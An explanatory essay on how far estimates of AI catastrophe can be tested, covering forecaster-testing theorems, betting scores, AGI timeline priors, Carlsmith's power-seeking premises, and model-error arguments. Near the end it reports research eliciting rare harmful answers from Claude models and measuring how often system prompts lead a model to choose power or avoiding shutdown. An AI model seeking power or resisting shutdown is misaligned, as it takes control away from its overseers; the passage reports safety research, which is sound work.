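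The argument uses a game in which Nature chooses the theory that generates the data and Bob chooses the theory he will announce. If Bob knew Nature's choice, he could announce it and pass 95% of the time. If he knew only that Nature was choosing at random among several theories, and with what probabilities, he could announce their weighted average, which is also a theory, and pass just as often. Bob can therefore pass 95% of the time against any strategy of Nature's that he knows. The minimax theorem then implies that he can do almost as well without knowing it, because there is a single way of choosing a theory at random that passes with a probability as close to 95% as he likes, whatever the data turn out to be. Bob can work out this method without knowing anything about the world, though he needs to know a good deal about the test.

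For a single yes-or-no event, a forecaster who knows nothing doesn't even need to randomise. If Alice wants a true expert to pass at least 95% of the time, she must pass anyone who says 20%, whichever way the event turns out, because that forecast gives both outcomes a probability above 5%. Her test therefore can't reject the worried group's median, just as Cournot's principle couldn't.

The theorem assumes that Alice allows every theory and that Bob knows her test before he announces his theory. Keeping the test secret would help her somewhat. In one two-period example, where the true theory need only pass with probability 3/8, Bob can pass with nearly that probability if he anticipates the test, but Alice can limit him to 1/4 if she anticipates how he will randomise. Bob must also be able to find his strategy. The minimax theorem proves that one exists without showing how to construct it,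 and other researchers have studied experts with limited computing power. With unlimited data, some tests can eventually catch an ignorant forecaster, but Bob can pick any date in advance and, with high probability, avoid failing before then.

People who publish estimates of AI catastrophe presumably don't pick them at random, but the theorem still matters because it limits what passing a test can prove by itself. A tester with independent reasons to think a forecaster is honest can still learn a lot from the forecaster's record.

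### Demanding a forecast that could be refuted

Alice could make a tougher demand, based on Popper's criterion. She could refuse to pay for any theory that doesn't declare something impossible, and punish Bob if something his theory calls impossible happens. This would exclude forecasts of both 0.12% and 20%, since neither rules anything out. Olszewski and Sandroni examine this contract in *Falsifiability* (2008).

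Suppose someone will draw a ball from an urn, and the ball may be any of ten colours. Alice pays Bob $100 to name a colour that cannot come up, and charges him $900 if it does. Bob knows nothing about the urn. If he always names red, he could lose badly, because all the balls may be red. If he picks the colour at random, his chance of being wrong is 10% whatever the urn contains, and he expects a profit of $10. A penalty above $1,000 would deter Bob, but it would also deter an expert who knew that the ten colours were equally common, because the expert would face the same 10% chance of being wrong.

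A longer series of observations makes cheating easier. Bob can rule out one random sequence for the first ten coin tosses, another for the next eleven, another for the next twelve, and so on forever. His theory is falsifiable at every stage, because some further run of tosses could always contradict it. But the chance that the data ever will contradict it is at most 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + …, which adds up to 1 in 512. Bob does worse with a single yes-or-no event, because a random guess fails half the time. But an expert who knew that the true probability was 50% would fail just as often if Alice forced him to call one outcome impossible.

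Paying Bob only when the data agree with his theory doesn't work either. Under some technical conditions, any such contract that attracts an informed Bob also attracts an ignorant one. Olszewski and Sandroni found a contract with penalties that separates them, using Popper's example of white swans. For whatever theory Bob announces, Alice finds a number *m* so large that the theory gives at most a 1% chance that the first non-white swan will appear after at least *m* white ones. She pays Bob slightly more than 1% of the penalty in advance, and he owes her the whole penalty if the first non-white swan does appear that late. An informed Bob expects to profit. An ignorant Bob who judges every contract by its worst case will refuse, because the first non-white swan might appear late enough to trigger the penalty for nearly every theory he could have announced. The contract works only if the supply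 of swans is unlimited and an ignorant Bob is this pessimistic.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue that Popper's criterion recovers some of its power if the informed expert can gather more information. In the urn example, an expert who can look again might learn that a colour is absent. He could then accept a penalty large enough to deter someone with a 10% chance of being wrong. Nobody has a comparable way to establish that an AI catastrophe is impossible or certain.

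### Restricting the theories

Bob's trick works only if he can announce any theory, including an average of other theories. If Alice knows that one of two theories is true, and has enough data to tell them apart, Bob can do little better than guess. Olszewski and Sandroni show that if her test passes the true theory 95% of the time, his guaranteed chance of passing is at most 52.5%. But one century would probably not supply enough data to tell a probability of 0.12% from one of 20%.

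Alice can allow many more than two theories. In another of their examples, she excludes only theories whose forecasts stay too close to 50% too much of the time. She passes a theory only if it gave the data many times the probability that coin tossing would have given them. With enough data, a true expert whose theory is allowed will nearly always pass, and Bob cannot guarantee himself more than a small chance of passing. Alice can insist on this large margin because she has excluded coin tossing, whereas in the ten-question test it would have made her fail an expert who believed in coin tosses.

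Pomatto works out which restrictions are strong enough in general. His condition uses an observer who spreads belief over all the allowed theories and forecasts with their weighted average. Alice can test Bob if, for some way of spreading the belief, this average is very different from every allowed theory. She passes him only if he gave the data a higher probability than the observer did. A single yes-or-no event can never fully meet this condition. Even if Alice allows only "certain" and "impossible", the average is 50%, and Bob can pass half the time by tossing a coin.

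Other researchers have changed the test. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) considers theories of the kind that statisticians normally use, and requires the expert to name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about later frequencies. An expert who knows the true process can pass this test, and an ignorant one can't manipulate it. Colin Stewart gives the tester prior beliefs about which processes are likely, and lets true experts fail in cases that those beliefs make improbable. Both methods require Alice to know something about the world before she tests anyone. With AI catastrophe, that knowledge is much of what the sceptics and the worried group disagree about.

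### Comparing two forecasters

Alice may do better by comparing Bob with a rival. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that expert to any desired precision within a fixed time. The test is based on which expert gave the observed outcomes the higher probability, and Alice needs no prior knowledge of the process to use it.

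To see why a rival makes such a difference, suppose a coin toss decides whether the climate is one where it rains on 10% of days or on 90%. If Bob is alone, he can say 50% on the first day and adjust as the days pass. Those are the correct forecasts for the whole process, coin toss included, so Alice has no grounds to fail him. A rival who knows that the climate is dry will say 10% from the start and forecast better at first. After a week or so of mostly dry days, however, Bob will be saying nearly 10% as well. The theorem allows for this, because it guarantees that either the test picks the informed expert or the other expert's forecasts were close to the informed one's (Kavaler and Smorodinsky 2017, *On Comparison Of Experts*).

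The guarantee does not hold if neither expert knows anything. *Manipulability of comparative tests* (2009) shows that several ignorant experts, working independently, can all produce forecasts that are likely to pass, whatever the data turn out to be. Comparing the two groups' medians for AI catastrophe would favour one group, but it could not show that either was informed.

Experts can also be compared through incentives, which requires only one event. Barreras and Riascos (2019), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, propose a contract that pays each expert the amount by which his Brier score beats his rival's, plus a small bonus. An expert who knows the true probability expects to gain. One who knows he is ignorant, and fears that his rival may not be, will refuse if he judges the contract by its worst case. The screening therefore depends little on the event itself and mostly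 on who accepts. The contract screens out people who doubt their own knowledge, but a confident forecaster who is mistaken will also accept. On a bet over AI catastrophe, someone sure that the probability is 0.12% and someone sure that it is 20% would each expect to win by (0.20 − 0.0012)², or about 0.04, before the bonus, so both would accept.

### Betting against the forecaster

Shafer's test by betting gives a meaningful result after one outcome, whereas calibration and Al-Najjar and Weinstein's comparison need many. In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), a sceptic may buy bets at prices set by the forecaster's probabilities. If the forecaster gives an event 1%, a ticket that pays $100 if it happens costs $1. A sceptic who buys the ticket before the outcome is known, and wins, has multiplied the stake by 100, and that multiple measures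 the evidence against the forecaster. The sceptic can use play money, so a bet on extinction needs no real payout.

An event happening and not happening provide very unequal amounts of evidence about a forecast. If the forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, a dollar bet at those odds returns $5 if it was placed on the event happening, but only $1.25 if it was placed on the event not happening.

| Forecast | Largest multiple if the event happens | Largest multiple if it doesn't |
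|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 833 | 1.001 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.01 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |

Each of these multiples requires the sceptic to stake everything on one outcome, but a sceptic can also split the stake. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and wants to test the 0.12% estimate could bet 20 cents of each dollar on catastrophe and 80 cents against it. Each dollar would become $167 after a catastrophe and 80 cents otherwise. That 167-fold return is the likelihood ratio calculated earlier. Shafer shows that every such bet is equivalent to naming a rival forecast, and that the multiple is always the likelihood ratio between the rival forecast and the one being tested.

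If the forecaster's probabilities are right, a sceptic who bets a dollar ends up with a dollar on average, so the chance of turning it into $100 or more is at most 1%. Statisticians call a multiple with this property an e-value. Shafer suggests that a multiple of 5 might deserve attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. On that scale, one catastrophe could discredit an estimate of 1% or lower, but a single outcome could at most raise doubts about an estimate of 20%.

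To build stronger evidence against the forecaster, the sceptic must keep betting, staking the winnings from each bet on the next so that the gains compound. If every event were forecast at 20% and none happened, a sceptic who staked everything each time would need 21 bets to turn $1 into more than $100. The sceptic can choose each bet after seeing the last result, and can stop at any time without weakening the evidence.

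*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) applies the method to economic models as new data arrive. For forecasts one period ahead, the multiples combine by multiplication. Forecasts further ahead overlap, because each new one comes out before the last has resolved, so the combined figure no longer has the same guarantee. Long-range AI forecasts overlap for decades. Statisticians have also not yet agreed on thresholds for e-values.

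The epidemiologist Sander Greenland (2021) objects in *There are natural scores* that there are countless possible betting scores, and that a researcher needs to justify choosing one by the study's goals. The objection is weaker for a yes-or-no event, because the sceptic only has to decide how to divide the stake between yes and no. A forecast of how many people an AI accident might kill allows many more ways to bet, and a sceptic who picks badly could miss a serious error in the forecast.

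A sceptic's failure to win bets against a forecaster is poor evidence that the forecaster knows anything. If Alice, the sceptic, announces her betting strategy in advance and rejects any forecaster against whom she multiplies her stake by 20, she will reject a true expert at most 5% of the time. Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem then applies to her test, so Bob, who knows nothing, can pass it over any fixed number of rounds with a probability close to 95%. On a single event he can say 50%, and Alice can then at most double her stake.

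## Which parts of an estimate can be checked against data?

Critics can test more of a probability estimate when the forecaster shows how they reached it. Estimates for AI usually combine several inputs, such as how long researchers have been trying to build a given kind of system, how likely such a system is to escape human control, and how often present systems misbehave. Data can contradict some of these inputs long before anyone learns the outcome.

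### Seventy years without success

One such input is the number of years that have passed without an outcome occurring. AI became a research field at a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956, and 70 years later researchers have not produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what someone who knew little more than this record should expect.

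Davidson started from a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a different problem. If all you know about the sun is that it has risen every day so far, how sure should you be that it will rise tomorrow? Laplace assumed that the chance is the same every day but unknown, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. After *n* trials without a success, his rule gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding. If each year of AI research counts as a trial, 70 failures give a 1/72 chance of AGI in the coming year. The chance of failing in every one of the 74 years to 2100 is

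71/72 × 72/73 × … × 144/145 = 71/145,

or about 49%, so the chance of AGI by 2100 is about 51%.

Most of the terms cancel, so the answer is very nearly the share of all trials, past and future, that are still to come. It therefore depends heavily on when the count begins. Starting in 1800, with the industrial revolution, lowers the answer to 25%. Starting in 2000, Davidson's date for when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises it to 73%.

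Measuring trials in months or decades instead of years hardly changes the forecast for 2100, but measuring them by the amount of research, which grows over time, changes it a great deal. In 2021, Davidson calculated that Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if a trial was a calendar year, 71% if it was a year of work by one researcher, and 14% if it was a 1% increase in all the work done so far. The 71% implies that researchers would do about two and a half times as much work between 2021 and 2036 as in the field's entire previous history. Employment records could disprove that assumption, but they can't show whether calendar years or researcher-years are the right unit.

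Laplace's rule also has a more basic fault. It gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so in 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. Davidson instead chooses a lower probability for the first trial. If this is 1/*N*, then with his preferred setting for how quickly failures lower the estimate, the chance for the next year after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson prefers a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central choice. The table gives the resulting chance of AGI by 2100 for someone forecasting at the end of 2026.

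| First-trial probability | Count starts in 1800 | Count starts in 1956 | Count starts in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 25% | 51% | 73% |
| 1/100 | 19% | 30% | 37% |
| 1/300 | 12% | 17% | 19% |
| 1/1,000 | 6% | 6% | 7% |

The starting date matters much less once the first-trial probability is low, but the forecast then depends mainly on that probability. The record of failure provides some evidence about it. Seventy failures in a row had a probability of only 1/71 with Laplace's prior, but 81% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, so the record favours 1/300 over Laplace's value by nearly 60 to 1. It favours 1/1,000 over 1/100 by only 1.6 to 1, which is too weak to settle which is right. Both values are reasonable, yet 1/1,000 puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 6% and 1/100 puts it at 30%.

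To narrow the range, Davidson turned to reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and technologies that transform work and society. If transformative technologies appear less than once a century, for example, the chance in any one year should be below 1/100. Historians could use data to dispute that frequency, but its relevance to AGI is a matter of judgment, and Davidson considers all these arguments fairly weak. He combined several versions of the model, including some that count researchers' work or computing power, and estimated the probability of AGI at about 8% by 2036 (with a plausible range of 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100.

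A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson accepts that research isn't really a series of independent attempts. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after the first few decades these models agreed with the simpler one to within a factor of two. Treating research as repeated trials may therefore introduce little error, but the agreement doesn't make the inputs more reliable.

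The model also leaves out most of the available evidence. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the six years of failure since Davidson made his calculation lower the chance for the next year from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, however much AI systems improved over those years. Davidson left this evidence out deliberately and meant the result as a starting point, to be revised by people who know how close the technology is.

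### Carlsmith's six premises

AGI's arrival would be only one step towards a catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the path into six premises about the period to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the previous ones are true. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. The last column of the table shows what could settle each premise.

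| Premise | Probability | Running product | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% | Whether anyone builds such a system |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | What companies build and customers buy |
| 3. Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | Experience with real systems, in part |
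| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | The damage |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | Only the outcome itself |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | No observation, since it is a judgment of value |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is about 5%. Evidence could settle the first, second and fourth premises while people are still alive to examine it. But each is a single event, so its occurrence would barely test Carlsmith's 65% or 80%, just as one election barely tests an election forecast. The later probabilities are also conditional on earlier premises, so if nobody builds the systems described in the first premise, the 40% for the third can't be tested against data.

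Carlsmith's 2021 decomposition commits him to specific revisions of his 5% total as premises come true, which a forecaster who gives only the total avoids. If AI systems caused a trillion dollars of damage in the way the fourth premise describes, his estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise to 38%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so it doesn't show which premises he had revised. Raising the probability of the third premise from 40% to 80% would double the original estimate, but so could raising each of the first five by ten percentage points or less. Checking whether the increase was justified would require different evidence in each case.

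Small changes in the premises' probabilities matter because the probabilities are multiplied together. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all of them, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. titotal notes that when several factors each contain an independent error, their product tends to spread over many orders of magnitude.

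Critics argue more specifically that long chains of premises tend to make estimates too low, a problem the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they underestimate how likely the later ones would be given those steps. Nate Silver's forecast for Trump probably went wrong in this way. People are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps almost automatically lowers the result. Six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%, and twenty multiply to 12%. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. For example, scientists might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive.

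Carlsmith accepts the last point. He describes his total as a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for the routes it omits. The total also excludes other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using AI to do harm. On the other two points, he replies that using fewer steps risks hiding how many things must go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. He also restated the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement between the two results is only weak support, because he chose the three new probabilities after growing used to the original six.

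Another response is to replace each single probability with a range and carry the uncertainty through the multiplication. Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and arrived at a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from AGI that escapes control. Bates argues that "means are misleading" when inputs vary by orders of magnitude, and that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. A commenter on the forum version thought Bates was far too confident in summarising the results with a geometric mean.

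The choice of mean can change the answer. Suppose you think the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The geometric mean is 1%, but your probability that the catastrophe will happen is the ordinary average, about 5%. Both means summarize the same beliefs, so data can't show that either is wrong. It could only narrow the ranges that went into the calculation.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

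Every estimate also depends on an input that its author usually leaves out, the probability that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write *A* for "the argument is sound" and *X* for the catastrophe. The probability of the catastrophe is then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

A risk report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its reasoning is correct. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the chance that the reasoning contains a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is also one in a thousand. The case where the reasoning is correct then adds about one in a billion to the overall probability of catastrophe, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the published figure, almost entirely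 because the reasoning might be flawed.

Some data show how often careful people make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

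An argument can fail in its calculations, in its model of the particular case, or in the underlying theory. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American weapons designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's calculation that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth's interior.

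Particle colliders provide the closest parallel to AI, because physicists have had to estimate the chance that an experiment would destroy the planet. One study estimated that a collider at Brookhaven had a less than two in a billion chance per year of creating a dangerous form of matter. The argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied on the Earth's survival so far, which any living observer would find however high the risk was. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument does not necessarily understate the danger.

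*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva. A number that small is almost no guide to the actual risk, because the argument behind it could be wrong. If the argument has one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, and the chance of a disaster in that case is one in a million, the total risk is about 10<sup>−10</sup> whether the calculation gives 10<sup>−40</sup> or 10<sup>−400</sup>.

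Model error also affects the two medians from the 2023 study very differently. Suppose each median has a 10% chance of resting on a bad argument, and that someone who discarded the argument would put the risk at 5%. The sceptics' median then rises from 0.12% to 0.61%, about five times as high, while the worried group's falls from 20% to 18.5%. Anyone who publishes a very small probability therefore has to defend the reliability of the argument as well as the number.

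The formula still requires guesswork. Error rates in similar work can suggest a value for P(not *A*), but P(*X* | not *A*) is the risk in a world that the forecaster has misunderstood. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no model can estimate its own chance of being wrong or the risk if it is, so an honest forecaster always has to guess.

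Independent arguments can reduce guesswork. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three reasons black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. First, they should evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped charged black holes made by cosmic rays and survived. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have been made by cosmic rays elsewhere and destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster requires all three reasons to fail, and astronomical observations directly support the third. Arguments about AI seldom have such independent support, because most depend on the same disputed assumptions about how future systems will behave.

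### Learning from smaller failures

Ord and colleagues recommend another check. If a theory of large disasters also predicts how often smaller ones happen, people can compare those predictions with the record. Asteroid impacts are the standard example of this working. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as energy rises. They can extend this relationship to impacts nobody has seen, and estimate separately how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this calculation because an asteroid is a purely physical system. But titotal points out that the data can't be used to estimate whether people would deflect the asteroid.

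The relationship between the size of events and their frequency may change when human behaviour produces them. In the terrorism data that titotal used to illustrate the dangers of extrapolation, the exponent describing how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger varied between 1.5 and 3 over the fifty years. The extrapolation has to cover seven orders of magnitude, so that difference changes the answer by a factor of more than ten billion.

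Engineers use a different method for machines with several layers of protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, which dates from 1979, analyses faults at nuclear plants that fell short of an accident and calculates how close each one came to damaging a reactor core. Suppose a plant's emergency generator fails. The core is in danger only if the plant also loses power from the grid and the remaining backups fail. If those two events have probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a hundred while the generator is out of service, multiplying them gives a one-in-100,000 chance of core damage. The programme counts a faulty condition as a precursor if it adds at least one in a million to the probability of core damage. The NRC's list for 2024 includes several faulty generators, among them one with an oil leak from a failed gasket.

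This record can show that parts of a risk estimate are wrong even if no meltdown has occurred. If a plant's safety analysis predicts a certain fault once in fifty years and it happens three times in five, the analysis is wrong. But the method depends on a reliable model of the whole plant to show what else would have to fail before a meltdown. Nobody has an equivalent model of the barriers between a misbehaving AI system and the end of civilisation.

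AI researchers have tested a similar extrapolation on language models. Companies typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before releasing it to users who send billions, so a response too rare to appear in the tests may appear after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict such responses from small samples.

Their method works even if the model never misbehaves during the test. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of complying each time someone repeats it. The researchers measure this chance, which they call the elicitation probability, for each query and look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for large *n* the score −log(−log *p*) should rise in a straight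 line with log *n*, where *p* is the highest elicitation probability in a sample of *n* queries. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger *n*.

For example, suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the worst in a thousand has 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the straight line continues, it will shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase in queries, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A company that had seen only a thousand queries, all of them apparently harmless, would therefore have reason to expect harmful responses as the number of queries grew.

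Jones and colleagues could check such forecasts by running the larger sample. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely several of Anthropic's Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. Forecasts of the worst case among 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The table compares their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An error of 1 means forecasts were off by a factor of ten on average, and an error of 2 means they were off by a factor of a hundred.

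| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell-curve method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful answers | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The last row comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play. They asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to gain power or avoid being shut down. The extreme-value method did much better than the alternative on this measure, though its estimates were still typically off by about a factor of ten. In the experiments on harmful answers, the extreme-value method underestimated the highest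 elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

These results show that part of a risk estimate can be checked in the same way as a weather forecast, by comparing a stated prediction with a later measurement and calculating the error. But the larger samples were at most a thousand times the size of the smaller ones, whereas going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would require extrapolating by a factor of a million. The test queries and the later ones also came from the same source, while real attackers change their approach when it fails. And a model's answer to a multiple-choice question about power may be a poor guide to how it would act if it had power.

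### Warnings that may not come first

All these methods assume that small failures resemble large ones, and titotal doubts that this is true of AI. Even if present systems had caused enough deaths to establish a trend, that trend would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, however dangerous later systems might be. Similarly, counting accidents with horse-drawn carriages would not have helped anyone estimate deaths from cars.

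Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, make a related objection to the search for warning signs. AI companies' safety policies often assume that a model will show some weaker ability (a precursor capability) before it acquires a dangerous one. This assumption can fail in three ways. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor so closely that it appears before the next scheduled test. The same improvement may produce both abilities at once. Or a breakthrough may produce the dangerous ability without the expected precursor.

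Testers can also miss an ability that a model already has. In one set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When researchers gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

Warning signs can still be useful evidence, but how much their absence matters depends on how reliably dangerous systems would show them. Suppose harmless AI systems would show a certain warning sign 30% of the time. If dangerous ones would show it 90% of the time, its absence favours harmlessness by 0.70/0.10, or 7 to 1. If dangerous ones would show it only half the time, the ratio falls to 1.4 to 1. Nuclear engineers can estimate such percentages because an accident would involve the same pumps and generators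 that fail in ordinary operation, but for AI, people have to guess them.

### Insurers, simulated experts and safety cases

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to organise this guesswork. One group writes detailed stories of AI disasters, and insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely each disaster is and how much it would cost. The two groups then repeat the process. There is a precedent in terrorism insurance, where a US government programme asked insurers in 2024 to estimate their losses from an event that had never happened, a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

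The mathematics starts from a standard insurance model. Disasters happen at random at some average rate, each causes a random loss, and the total loss is the sum. If one kind of disaster happens once in 500 years on average and costs $50 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Writing more stories moves disasters from the third group into the second. In their model, this improves on estimates that use only past events, under certain assumptions about its cost.

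That result is about the model and doesn't show that underwriters judge AI disasters well. Property records and the costs of past accidents could show that an underwriter's estimate of the damage from a given disaster is wrong. The estimate of its frequency is much harder to disprove, because a disaster that happens once in 500 years on average has an 82% chance of not happening in any particular century.

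Expert judgment plays a similar part in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined an argument that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks. They put probabilities on its parts using the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasons, but they used language models instead of experts. Other people can rerun this procedure and read all the reasoning, which is rarely possible with a human panel. But if the language models share a mistaken assumption, rerunning the procedure will reproduce the mistake.

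Barrett and colleagues also calculated how reliable each part of the argument would have to be. The fragment they studied had seven parts, all of which had to be true. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each part needed 99.3% confidence, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion would be only 48%. They doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in claims about future events, and they expect a complete safety case to be harder still because it would have many more parts. Their calculation treats the parts as independent. Several separate arguments for the same claim would raise confidence in it, as they did for the collider. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them is.

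Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) chose not to give a number in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They instead trace a path from an initial failure through real-world effects, large-scale spread, failed intervention and a civilisation-wide catastrophe to a failure of recovery. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, because evidence for one does not automatically support the whole path. The forecasts that Jones and colleagues tested concern the start of such a path, where a model gives a harmful answer or makes a bad choice. Anyone estimating the chance of extinction also has to explain why people scattered across every continent would all die, and no sample of model outputs, however large, contains data on that.

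## How much can nearer events tell us about the final outcome?

Forecasters can find out before 2100 whether an AI system has swung an election or killed a million people. They call such an event a crux if learning whether it happened would change their probability for the outcome they care about most, which they call the ultimate question. A usable crux has a deadline and written rules for deciding whether it happened. The forecaster gives two conditional probabilities for the ultimate question, one if the crux happens and one if it doesn't.

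These two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each case, must average out to the forecaster's current estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 3%, gives a crux a 10% chance of happening, and says that it would raise the risk to 12%. That case contributes 10% of 12%, or 1.2 percentage points, to the 3%. The other 1.8 points must come from the 90% chance that the crux doesn't happen, so the estimate must fall to 2% in that case. A forecaster who would raise the estimate if the crux happened but leave it at 3% otherwise is being inconsistent.

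A crux therefore commits a forecaster to revising their estimate by a known date, which an estimate for 2100 alone does not. The same rule limits the size of the revision. A crux with a 10% chance of happening can't raise a 3% estimate above 30%, even if extinction can't happen without it. For the median sceptic of 2023, whose estimate was 0.12%, the limit would be 1.2%.

### Measuring the value of an answer

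A good crux has to be reasonably likely and has to make a difference. The value of information combines the two. If *c* is the crux and *U* the ultimate question, it is

VOI = P(*c*) × D(P(*U* | *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × D(P(*U* | not *c*), P(*U*)),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

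This divergence is the gain in log score that someone who believes *q* expects from reporting *q* instead of *p*. The value of information is therefore the gain in log score that a forecaster expects from learning the answer to the crux.

In the example, the rise from 3% to 12% has a divergence of 0.0807 (with natural logarithms), and the fall to 2% has one of 0.0019. Weighting these by 10% and 90% gives a total of 0.0098. Forecasters put this number in context by dividing it by the maximum possible value, which comes from learning the outcome of the ultimate question itself. For an estimate *p*, the maximum is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), or 0.135 when *p* is 3%. The crux is worth about 7% of the maximum, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the unlikely case in which it happens.

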